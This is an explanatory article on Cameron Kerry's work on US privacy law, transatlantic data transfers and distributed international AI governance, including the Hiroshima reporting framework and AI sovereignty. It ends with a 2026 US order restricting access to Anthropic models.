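# Cameron Kerry on transatlantic AI governance and US privacy law

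## Who is Cameron Kerry, and what did he take from his time in government?

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer and former government official who writes about privacy law and the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He worked at the US Department of Commerce from 2009 to 2013, mostly as general counsel and for a few weeks as acting secretary. According to his Brookings staff profile, *Cameron F. Kerry*, he leads the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of roundtables among officials and outside experts from several countries, and a project that follows the long debate over a federal privacy law.

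Kerry's AI work deals largely with how different governments' rules fit together. Much of the negotiating happens in the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The G7 is a group of large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year. The OECD is a body of mostly wealthy countries that collects economic data and agrees on policy standards. The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules. Its AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Kerry came to these questions through privacy, and he still explains AI policy by pointing to what he saw at the Commerce Department.

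### Four years at the Commerce Department

President Barack Obama nominated Kerry as general counsel of the U.S. Commerce Department on April 20, 2009, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously on May 21, according to the department's profile from his time there. He oversaw more than 325 lawyers and ranked third in the department. He also co-chaired its Internet Policy Task Force, which brought together the Commerce agencies that deal with the internet.

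Kerry was acting secretary of commerce for less than four weeks. Rebecca Blank, the previous acting secretary, resigned on May 31, 2013, according to her U.S. Commerce Department page, and the department's archive dates Kerry's page as acting secretary to June 1. Penny Pritzker was sworn in as secretary on June 26, according to the department's list of announcements. Kerry gave his last public speech as general counsel on August 28, and Brookings announced his appointment on December 17.

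He also returned to legal practice as senior counsel at Sidley Austin, where he worked on privacy, security and trade. In a note to a 2016 paper on digital policy, he disclosed that he had advised clients on some of the issues the paper covers.

### The 2012 privacy blueprint

The United States regulates privacy by sector, with separate federal laws for areas such as health records and credit reports. In 2012, most other businesses operated under "notice and choice", in which a company posts a privacy policy and the customer accepts it or goes elsewhere. Kerry (2013), in *U.S. Commerce Department General Counsel Cameron F. Kerry Delivers Keynote Address*, argued that this model had stopped working. Nobody can read every notice, and surveys showed that most consumers who see a link to a privacy policy assume that it protects them.

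The Obama administration's answer was the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012), which came out on February 23 of that year. Kerry co-chaired the interagency subcommittee that produced it, and Brookings credits him with leading its development. Its core was a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which despite the name had no legal force of its own. It listed seven rights:

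- control over what personal data companies collect and how they use it
- clear information about privacy and security practices
- respect for context, meaning that companies use data in ways that fit the setting in which the consumer gave it
- secure handling
- access to one's data, and the correction of errors
- reasonable limits on what companies collect and keep
- accountability, meaning that companies have measures in place to make sure they honor the other six

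Kerry summed up respect for context as "No surprises." The limit on collection is an early form of what later bills call data minimization. The White House gave the example of a game company that records the unique identifier of each player's phone so that players can save their progress, and said such a company should consider whether a less revealing identifier would work.

The administration chose to put these general principles into practice through codes of conduct rather than regulation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce agency, would bring together companies, consumer groups, academics and state attorneys general. The participants would set their own procedures and try to agree on a code for a particular market. Each company would then decide whether to adopt it. If a company publicly promised to follow a code and then broke it, the Federal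 Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could treat the breach as a deceptive practice, as it already did when companies broke their own privacy policies.

So a company's public promise to follow a code made it binding, and no agency had to approve the text. Official approval would have required legislation. The White House asked Congress to let the FTC review codes and to exempt companies that followed them from enforcement of the corresponding parts of the new law. It also asked Congress to let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the seven rights directly. Any such law raises the question of preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. The White House discussed the balance between federal and state roles in a separate passage.

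The obvious weakness is that a company with bad habits could stay out. To encourage companies to join, the White House said that consumers would trust participants more and that the FTC would count adherence in their favor in any investigation. It also expected the process to move quickly, citing internet standards groups that make progress within months. But the start was slow. The first code, which covered only how mobile apps should describe their data practices on small screens, reached the testing stage in July 2013, about 17 months after the blueprint.

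### The Snowden leaks

Kerry had been acting secretary for less than a week and was finishing a draft bill to turn the blueprint into law when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). *High Technology, Consumer Privacy, and U.S. National Security* (Donohue, 2014) dates the first publication to June 5, 2013.

Kerry has written about the episode at length twice. In *Bridging the internet-cyber gap* (2016), he drew lessons from it for the next president. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he compared it with a new order that barred foreigners from an American company's most advanced AI models. The first news story concerned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The second revealed PRISM, an NSA program that gathered international internet traffic,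 and included a slide showing the logos of nine American internet companies. It reported that the agency was "tapping directly into the central servers" of these companies, a claim Kerry says was wrong.

Obama then told Americans that "nobody is listening to your phone calls" and that PRISM did not apply to US citizens or to people living in the country, which implied that it did apply to foreigners abroad. (In 2016 Kerry said Obama made these remarks on the day of the PRISM story, but in 2026 he said it was the day after.) Companies that depended on foreign customers began to call the Commerce Department with what Kerry describes as a litany of complaints.

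By Kerry's account, the White House at first saw the leaks purely as a security problem and left Commerce and its own economic and technology offices out of the discussion. He recalls that he "ruffled some feathers" by pressing for a stronger message on privacy and for a discussion of the commercial damage. No outside witness confirms that he did. The closest contemporary evidence is his own August 2013 speech, in which he said that part of his role had been to raise the effects on business, trade and internet governance in discussions of security, including surveillance. The rest of the speech defended the government. Kerry cited an NSA figure that its analysts reviewed only 0.00004 percent of internet traffic, and he complained of heated rhetoric and protectionism. He was still in office and could hardly have said in public what he wrote later, so the speech is consistent with his account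 but doesn't prove it.

The policy changes are easier to confirm, since Kerry listed several of them in the speech as they were happening. Obama had directed the intelligence agencies to declassify more information, backed a review by the government's privacy oversight board and ordered a separate group to examine how the agencies collect signals intelligence. In January 2014 he issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which gave foreigners abroad privacy protections comparable to those of Americans. It also required the agencies to weigh commercial interests, including possible loss of trust in US firms. The companies began to publish reports on how many data requests they received. Kerry's 2026 article refers to an "independent board of experts", but his 2016 paper described it as a group of Obama's trusted former advisers and law school colleagues.

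Donohue, a law professor, told a House subcommittee in 2014 that the leaks had immediately harmed US firms. ITIF (2015), a technology policy think tank, cited its 2013 estimate that US cloud computing companies could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion by 2016, and judged that the real damage to the technology sector would far exceed that. The estimate was based on an assumed modest drop in foreign market share, not a count of lost contracts. Still, both sources support Kerry's basic point that surveillance policy had commercial costs that the first White House response ignored.

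The privacy bill suffered too. Kerry writes that he knew at once he could not finish it before leaving, because a proposal on how businesses handle data would look like an attempt to change the subject. The White House released a draft in early 2015, three years after the blueprint. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that industry would dominate the writing of the codes of conduct. Michael Burgess, the Republican who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, urged caution, while senior House Democrats called several provisions "deeply problematic." Congress never passed the bill. Kerry still supported the idea, and in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today*, Kerry (2018) again endorsed the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights while arguing for a federal law.

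The lessons Kerry drew in 2016 were mostly about which officials should take part in policy discussions. During Obama's first term he had started the Internet-Cyber Group, an informal dinner group of senior officials, so that those who focused on trade and innovation would talk to those who focused on threats. He thought the group had helped, but that the reaction to Snowden showed its shared understanding had not spread far enough. Under Obama's rules, economic agencies joined National Security Council meetings when international economic issues were on the agenda. Kerry wanted a presumption that such issues are always involved. He also called security and privacy "essential currency" in the digital economy, and ten years later he used the same phrase to describe trust in an argument about AI exports.

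### Why Europe restricts data transfers

Distrust did its most lasting damage to the law on transferring personal data across the Atlantic. Before the leaks, Kerry had warned European officials against undoing Safe Harbor, the arrangement that then allowed these transfers. The EU's top court struck it down two years after he left government.

European law restricts these transfers because a company could otherwise escape EU privacy rules by sending the data abroad. Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited sending personal data to outside countries, with exceptions for necessary transfers such as booking a foreign hotel. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on how organizations handle personal data, keeps the restriction and provides ways to satisfy it. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, the European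 Commission, the EU's executive, can issue an "adequacy decision", a finding that a country offers "essentially equivalent" protection. Data can then flow there freely. Without such a decision, companies must use other tools, mainly standard contract terms that bind the recipient.

The United States had no general privacy law, which made it an awkward candidate for adequacy. Safe Harbor, in place since 2000, therefore covered individual companies instead of the whole country. An American company certified that it followed a set of privacy practices, and the FTC could punish it if it didn't follow them. More than 4,000 companies had signed up by August 2013.

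But a company's promise does not bind the NSA. In cases brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. According to another law firm, WilmerHale, in *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that US surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Redress means that a person who suspects unlawful surveillance has somewhere effective to complain.

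Kerry had defended American surveillance differently in 2013, when he asked how many other countries have an independent board to review their intelligence gathering or a court that supervises some of the surveillance of foreigners. That is a fair reply to European governments with spy agencies of their own. It did not help in court, because the judges compared American practice with EU law, not with the practices of other countries' intelligence services.

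The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. To meet the objection about redress, the Biden administration created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints about surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. On October 31, Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union, asking it to set aside the judgment and annul the framework.

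A second threat came from Washington on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* to uphold President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the European Commission relied on the FTC 259 times in its 2023 decision, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). As Schrems's campaign group, noyb is hardly neutral here, but regulators are also concerned. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework.

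EU and US officials downplay the ruling. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes the Commerce Department's Alex Greenstein, who sees no practical effect because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission added that the judgment mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Greenstein seems right about the FTC, but this leaves out noyb's other complaint, that the review court sits inside the Justice Department and its independence depends on an executive order that a president can change. The first two arrangements failed because of problems with surveillance and redress.

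As of November 19, 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and the framework remained in force. Schrems had announced a new case in July, as Rath reported in *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026), but had not yet filed it.

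## What kind of international AI governance does he argue for?

Kerry wants governments to keep their own AI rules but make them work together, much as the transatlantic data arrangements tried to do for privacy. Policy specialists call this interoperability. He also wants many linked organizations to handle this work instead of one world regulator, an approach known as distributed governance. He makes both arguments mainly in papers with several co-authors, so few of the arguments are his alone.

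### The forum and its donors

Most of these papers come from the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings founded in 2019 with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Kerry leads it with Elham Tabassi of Brookings and Andrea Renda of CEPS. According to Brookings, the forum brings together senior officials from seven governments (Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and experts from companies, civil society and universities. They meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Published summaries attribute remarks to "one participant", so readers can't tell whether Kerry made a remark or agrees with it.

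The forum held nine dialogues in its first 18 months and its 29th in March 2026. A list from Brookings shows how the subjects have changed. In October 2022, participants discussed how companies would demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. They discussed generative AI and technical standards in 2023, and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, in 2024. More recent meetings covered sovereign AI (the subject of a separate 2026 report), the electricity and water that data centers use, and the uneven spread of AI's economic gains.

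Large AI companies help fund both Brookings and CEPS. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are unrestricted donors to Brookings. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, list Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members of CEPS. Both disclosures say that the views are the authors' own, and nothing here shows that donors shaped the conclusions. Still, the forum's donors have reason to like its main recommendations, because a company that sells AI worldwide saves money when national rules match and would probably prefer industry-led standards to international inspectors.

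### The 2021 recommendations

*Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), the forum's first major statement, gave seven reasons for governments to cooperate, most of them economic. AI research benefits from pooled data, talent and computing power. Conflicting rules can force a company to build different versions of the same model, which hurts small firms most. Common rules would also let specialized firms sell across borders, so one product could combine a Canadian language model, a Japanese video algorithm and French network analysis. The other reasons included open trade, shared problems such as climate change, trust in responsible AI, and the defense of democratic values against what the report called techno-authoritarian regimes, China above all.

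They did not ask for identical laws. Countries differ in legal tradition and economic structure, they wrote, and should go on competing over the best solutions. Their 15 recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Regulation and data (ten).** Governments should consider international cooperation when they draft AI policies, refine a common approach to responsible AI, and agree on a definition of AI, on the outline of a risk-based approach and on uses to prohibit. They should also cooperate within sectors such as health and finance, run a joint platform for regulatory experiments, compare how they use AI themselves, work together on accountability, and study how data rules affect AI research.
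- **Technical standards (four).** Standards should develop in steps as the technology matures. Governments should encourage Chinese participation on industry-led terms, extend trade rules on standards from goods to services, and pay for more academics and companies to take part.
- **Joint research (one).** Governments should agree on criteria and management for large international AI projects.

The platform for experiments concerns "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The authors wanted a shared record of these tests and thought governments could set one up quickly. If countries then aligned the design of their sandboxes, a developer might go through the process in one country and then sell in several.

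Kerry and his co-authors observed that security officials were alarmed by Chinese activity in standards bodies, while industry participants saw its effects differently. They proposed welcoming Chinese engineers but agreeing in advance on penalties, including trade measures, for anyone who used the process to stall a standard.

The models for the research proposal were CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station. A project on climate or disease would produce something useful and force governments to settle their differences over data, ethics and risk in a concrete case. This may be the most original of the 15 ideas, but it seems to have made the least progress. None of the 15 dialogues that Brookings lists from October 2022 to March 2026 was mainly about such a project.

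### The internet as a model

By 2025 there were so many AI initiatives that some people wanted a central authority to bring order to them. In the network paper, Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff argued that consolidation would be premature and that having many centers of governance was an advantage.

Kerry and colleagues model international AI governance on the internet, which has no central governing body. Internet traffic takes the fastest route between hubs and goes around any hub that fails. They claim three related benefits for AI governance organized this way: diversity, because governments can choose the forum that suits a problem; redundancy, because several bodies may work on the same problem; and resilience, because a stalled negotiation in one place doesn't stop the others. They accept that efforts will overlap and that some will fail, and treat these efforts as natural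 experiments.

They also appeal to Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects. Ten organizations can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. The added connections help organizations share information about risks, but the burden of coordination grows in the same way, because any two rulebooks could conflict.

Kerry took part in the reform of ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names, when the US government gave up its role there. He worked on it first as an official and later as a lawyer at the firm that advised on the new arrangement. The paper cites ICANN as evidence that companies, engineers and civil society groups can run something important without governments in charge. It also concedes that AI raises much broader policy questions than domain names do, and that the internet's designers left security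 and privacy to be fixed later.

A bigger difference is that a company can ignore a voluntary AI code and still sell its model. Everyone has a strong reason to follow the internet's basic protocols, because a computer can't communicate with the rest of the network without them.

Kerry and his co-authors give the G7 a special role. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI to the group's digital ministers. The OECD took up that work, and its 2019 AI principles spread to 44 countries and became the basis of a G20 declaration. Kerry and his co-authors think small groups of rich democracies are good at starting international efforts because they broadly agree, have the expertise, and have legal authority over many of the leading developers. Poorer countries then join efforts they did not design, and the co-authors accept that the G7 needs to reach more of these countries for its work to be legitimate.

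### Standards between Brussels and Washington

The EU's binding AI Act relies on "conformity assessment", in which a provider shows that its system meets the law's requirements. The US counterpart in the network paper is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary guidance on identifying and managing risks, and NIST designed it so that organizations could adapt it to their own circumstances.

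Kerry and colleagues see technical standards as a way to connect the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. A law can require a company to manage risk without saying how, and a standard can supply the procedure. If European regulators accept an international standard that American companies already use to apply the NIST framework, a company can do much of the work for both only once. The EU act favors international standards, and the NIST framework refers to them. The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, has members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards by early 2025.

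Government involvement could also undermine the bottom-up, research-driven features that make the standards system useful, according to a 2024 Brookings forum paper. Some participants in an April 2026 forum dialogue complained that small organizations and civil society groups have trouble joining the ISO process.

The European side is also behind schedule. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's high-risk duties by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect on August 2. The committee working on the act had its first European standard approved, which participants in the forum's July dialogue counted among the summer's successes. Until the high-risk duties apply, nobody will know how much shared standards reduce the cost of complying with them.

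### The Hiroshima AI Process

The best test of the network argument is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the authors cite as an example. G7 leaders launched it in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Meanwhile, EU and US officials agreed to draft a code of conduct for generative models, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from major developers that became the basis for the G7 code. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the advocacy group CAIDP, dates the code to October 30, 2023, about five months after the launch.

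The code asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and labeling AI-generated content. It had no system for checking whether they did. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD opened a reporting system in February 2025. Companies answer questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

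Kerry later helped evaluate the system. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed companies and civil society groups. (Meltzer, another of the ten authors, had moved to Amazon Web Services before the study came out.) Kerry and his colleagues found that companies benefited from having to write down who was responsible for what. But the 39 questions were so open-ended that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models.

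Even the detailed answers were mostly "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often didn't distinguish what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some of the leading model developers pointed readers to their own policy documents instead of answering. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped design the system had filed a report.

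The OECD released a revised version on May 28, 2026. It separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI, so that each can skip irrelevant questions, and it adds tick-box answers, which make comparison easier. These changes address several of the complaints in the study, but not verification. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organization is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, though the OECD may remove an organization that is found to have given false information or acted against its own report.

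When the new version came out, more than 50 organizations had pledged to use it. The OECD (2026) list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with a preparatory school and the Paris transit operator. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on it, though they could still file later.

At their meeting on May 29, the G7's digital ministers praised the revised system as "a key multi-stakeholder platform". Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, with the heads of several AI companies as guests. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues point out.

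The work continued despite the leaders' silence because the OECD was running it, which supports the argument that networks are resilient. Organizations filed 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. But the process survived partly because it requires so little of anyone. A company can ignore it with almost no consequences, and governments have little reason to fight over it. The record shows that a network can produce a code quickly and keep it going, but not that the code has made any AI system safer.

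### A nuclear agency for AI?

The main alternative is a central body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to verify that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a similar body for AI, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in 2023. Its inspectors could check a developer's claims, which the OECD does not do. A single set of rules would also make it harder for companies to move to the most lenient country, a danger that Kerry and his co-authors acknowledge.

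Kerry and colleagues reply that AI is too varied and changes too fast for one institution. Unlike nuclear energy, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and most of its risks depend on the use. They add that a global body would be slow, and that rivalry between the United States and China would limit what it could agree on. The UN's record gives them some support. In 2024 its members sidestepped a proposal for a new UN body to coordinate AI standards, and they did not back a fund for poorer countries under the secretary-general's staff.

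This is a good answer to anyone who wants one agency to govern all AI, but it is weaker against a small inspectorate for the most powerful models. The authors say that, at least through 2024, only a few countries and large companies could afford to build such models, and a short list of developers is easier to inspect. The political objection still applies, since an inspectorate without either China or the United States would miss much of what it was meant to inspect. But the rivalry between those two countries is now dividing the network too. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in the forum's dialogue that month noted that no Western country had joined.

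A different criticism is that voluntary schemes lack enforcement, whoever runs them. At Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, responded in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments and civil society should have seats on the body. He also wanted its standards to be binding, because a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion".

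Wheeler takes his models from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and the task force can blacklist countries that fall short. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Neither system needs a world regulator with inspectors in every bank. Wheeler's argument is therefore largely compatible with distributed governance, but it suggests that Kerry's network needs penalties at the national level.

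The 2012 privacy blueprint had such a penalty for broken public promises. In principle the FTC could penalize a false Hiroshima report in the same way, but it would have trouble proving that a vague answer was false. Bogen and colleagues recommend more specific answers and a clear statement of which parts an outside auditor has checked. They also suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI or fund projects. That would reward companies for taking part, but a company that doesn't need the business could still stay out.

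### Mapping the rules

If nobody is in charge of the network, companies and officials need a way to navigate it. The best-known recent attempt to provide one, "anchors and hooks", comes from Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft toolkit the nonprofit published with Microsoft. Kerry helped write a forum briefing on the toolkit, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), which presents the mapping as a follow-up to the network paper's recommendations.

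The toolkit first sorts documents into a "stack", with broad declarations at the top, laws in the middle and detailed industry standards at the bottom. By its count, the stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. A "map" then plots each document by layer and by subject, such as transparency or safety, which shows crowded areas and gaps. An "anchor" is a document that others build on, and a "hook" connects an anchor to another subject or layer. For instance, the Hiroshima reporting system is an anchor for other work on risk management, and becomes a hook when someone links it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

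A French AI safety group, CeSIA, has tried a detailed comparison of that kind. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 percent of the questions in the new Hiroshima system refer to requirements that EU rules cover. Only 58 percent of those questions, or a little under half of the total, had strong or partial alignment. A company that has prepared its EU paperwork can therefore reuse a fair amount of it. For the rest, the comparison shows where the two systems differ, but somebody still has to decide whether to change one of them.

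In a November 30, 2026 statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to add a "Manchester Compact" to existing agreements, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China, so the compact could reach further than a G7 code, and it would add the independent checks that the Hiroshima reports lack. The United States will hold the G7 presidency that year and will have a large say in whether the Hiroshima process returns to the leaders' agenda.

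## How much should countries depend on foreign AI, and what rules should the US set?

Linked institutions can agree on rules for AI, but countries also need access to the technology, most of which comes from a few places. Tanner, Kerry and four colleagues (2026) asked how much of that dependence a government can avoid. Their report, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, came out in February through the Forum for Cooperation on AI, and Kerry later repeated its main argument under his own name.

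### Sovereignty as a spectrum

Kerry and his coauthors define AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to make its own decisions about the AI it builds, uses and depends on, and they treat it as a matter of degree. A government that rents an American model but could switch suppliers has more sovereignty than one that can't switch, even if neither builds its own model.

Governments want more sovereignty over AI partly because they worry that a foreign power could cut off or spy on critical systems. They also want a larger share of the profits, models that suit their own languages and laws, and a stronger voice in international talks. Singapore put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, partly to avoid a perceived "West Coast American bias" in existing models. But its developers built on Meta's Llama and then switched to Qwen, from the Chinese company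 Alibaba, so the project still depends on foreign technology.

The authors consider most of these aims legitimate but warn that governments can use the same language to justify censorship or protectionism. They distinguish industrial strategy from protectionism by asking whether a policy builds domestic capacity and keeps the market open, or discriminates against foreign suppliers to help a national champion.

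### Choke points in the AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI depends on, from minerals, energy and chips to data, models and applications. In several layers, one country or a handful of firms supply nearly everyone:

- **Minerals.** China does about 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing and produces 98 percent of its primary gallium.
- **Chips.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to do so, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.
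- **Memory.** Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.
- **Cloud computing.** American companies have about 70 percent of the European market.

A problem in a lower layer affects the layers above it. In 2023, after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China, Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. Even the two leading countries are vulnerable. The United States depends almost entirely on imports for critical minerals. China comes closest to controlling every layer, but its chipmakers lag behind Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

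Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could feasibly become fully self-sufficient in AI. A new chip factory often takes more than five years to build, and it is only one part of one layer. They also cite Kerry's earlier argument that the main inputs to AI benefit from economies of scale and that much of the research crosses borders. Countries that each tried to build everything would therefore duplicate spending and might end up with unused equipment.

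This is convincing, but few people propose full self-sufficiency. Supporters of EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years for pooled infrastructure and shared capacity, not a complete European stack. People mostly disagree about how much capacity to build and in which layers.

### Managed interdependence, applied to Europe

The authors' alternative is managed interdependence, which means reducing the risks of foreign AI through partnerships and varied suppliers. A government starts by asking four questions about each layer:

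1. Would a disruption here hold up the rest of the stack?
2. Can the government improve its position within a realistic period, such as three to five years?
3. Are there other suppliers or designs, or does one firm or country dominate?
4. Where dependence is unavoidable, can better rules, more suppliers or a different technical design reduce the exposure?

The answers show where spending would help most. The government then looks for several sources of critical inputs, builds spare capacity where it can, and forms partnerships so that no single failure stops everything. It also insists on open standards, which let it move data and software between suppliers. The approach also includes investment in talent and public data, and legal protections to keep sovereignty from becoming a pretext for surveillance.

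The European Union consumes about 20 percent of the world's chips and makes 9 percent, mostly older types. Chips are a critical layer of AI because nobody can train or run large models without them. There are few alternative suppliers of advanced chips, and the EU's position is unlikely to improve quickly. It hopes to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, but even then it would probably still need foreign designs and equipment.

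To manage the risk, Tanner and colleagues advise the EU to keep using good foreign technology while adding suppliers, and to try chip designs other than the graphics processors that now dominate. They also advise putting data centers where electricity is cheap instead of giving every member state a share. Europe has some leverage, since TSMC can't make its best chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML.

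Many firms compete to build AI applications, and a hospital system or a factory tool can be useful without being the most advanced AI in the world. The authors therefore recommend that Europe concentrate on applications and specialized models in the near term, while continuing to invest in large general models for later.

The report's ranking of countries is less helpful. It counts the EU, with the United States and China, as a leader across the stack because at least one member state scores well in every layer except computing hardware. Yet the EU imports more than 80 percent of its technology. Some of the data behind the ranking, such as internet use and numbers of software projects, measure activity and are weak evidence of which countries could cut off others' access to technology. The authors caution that the ranking is not definitive.

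### The case for building more at home

Kerry and Mishra (2026) give similar advice in a shorter article from March, *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*. They argue that AI creates value only inside real industries, and that countries should invest in data, institutions, talent and local knowledge as well as computing power. They advise countries to strengthen what they already do well, then use AI to move into related work that is worth more.

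Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that a country that starts with applications may never get beyond them. Money paid to foreign suppliers helps those suppliers grow and innovate, which makes it harder for a domestic company to catch up. They cite India as a country that began with applications. Its digital public services reach more than a billion people but rely heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing, and some Indian observers say the government is replacing foreign infrastructure too slowly. Tanner and colleagues also concede that an application can be "a thin wrapper over someone else's model." In that case, the foreign company can change its prices, its terms or the model itself, and the country can do little about it.

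One way around this is for countries to build a "third AI stack" together. Canada and Australia would supply minerals, the Netherlands chipmaking machines, Taiwan chips, and Japan and South Korea memory. The authors compare the idea to Airbus, which European countries built jointly, and recommend that most countries pursue it alongside their own applications. They admit that the alliance would be hard to organize and maintain. It would also remain subject to American influence for some time, because almost all AI models depend on American chip designs.

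TSMC also donates to Brookings. Like the cloud companies that donate to the forum, it has a commercial reason to prefer managed interdependence to national substitutes.

### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Four months after the report appeared, the United States gave its allies a practical test of the theory. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, had given a small group early access to its Mythos model in April so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Kerry had heard foreign diplomats complain that this program, Project Glasswing, was at first open only to US participants. A commentary from a London think tank, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), sets out what happened next:

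- **June 12.** The Trump administration barred everyone who was not a US national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries.
- **June 13.** Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide, Americans included.
- **June 26.** Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to a select group of large companies and agencies, all of them American.
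- **June 30.** The Commerce Department lifted the order in a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- **July 1.** Fable 5 was available to the public around the world again, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend Mythos access to international partners.

Chatham House connects the restrictions to concern about Mythos's ability to hack computer systems, but quotes no official explanation. Anthropic says Fable 5, which the order also covered, has stronger safeguards. The government was already in a legal battle with the company, which the Pentagon had labeled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. At the same time, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries. A government can reasonably worry about who else gets such a tool, but a ban by nationality is a crude way to keep it from attackers, and this one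 also cut off people who were using it for defense.

Managed interdependence would have helped because a European company with portable data and several suppliers could have switched to another model. It could also have used an open-weight model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it on their own machines, and the US government can't withdraw a copy that is already running in Europe.

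A second American supplier offers less protection, because it is subject to the same government. In late June, OpenAI said it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Contracts wouldn't have helped much either. The February report notes that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. Open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best proprietary ones. The report cites an estimate that they trail by 15 months on average, and adds that the gap may shrink.

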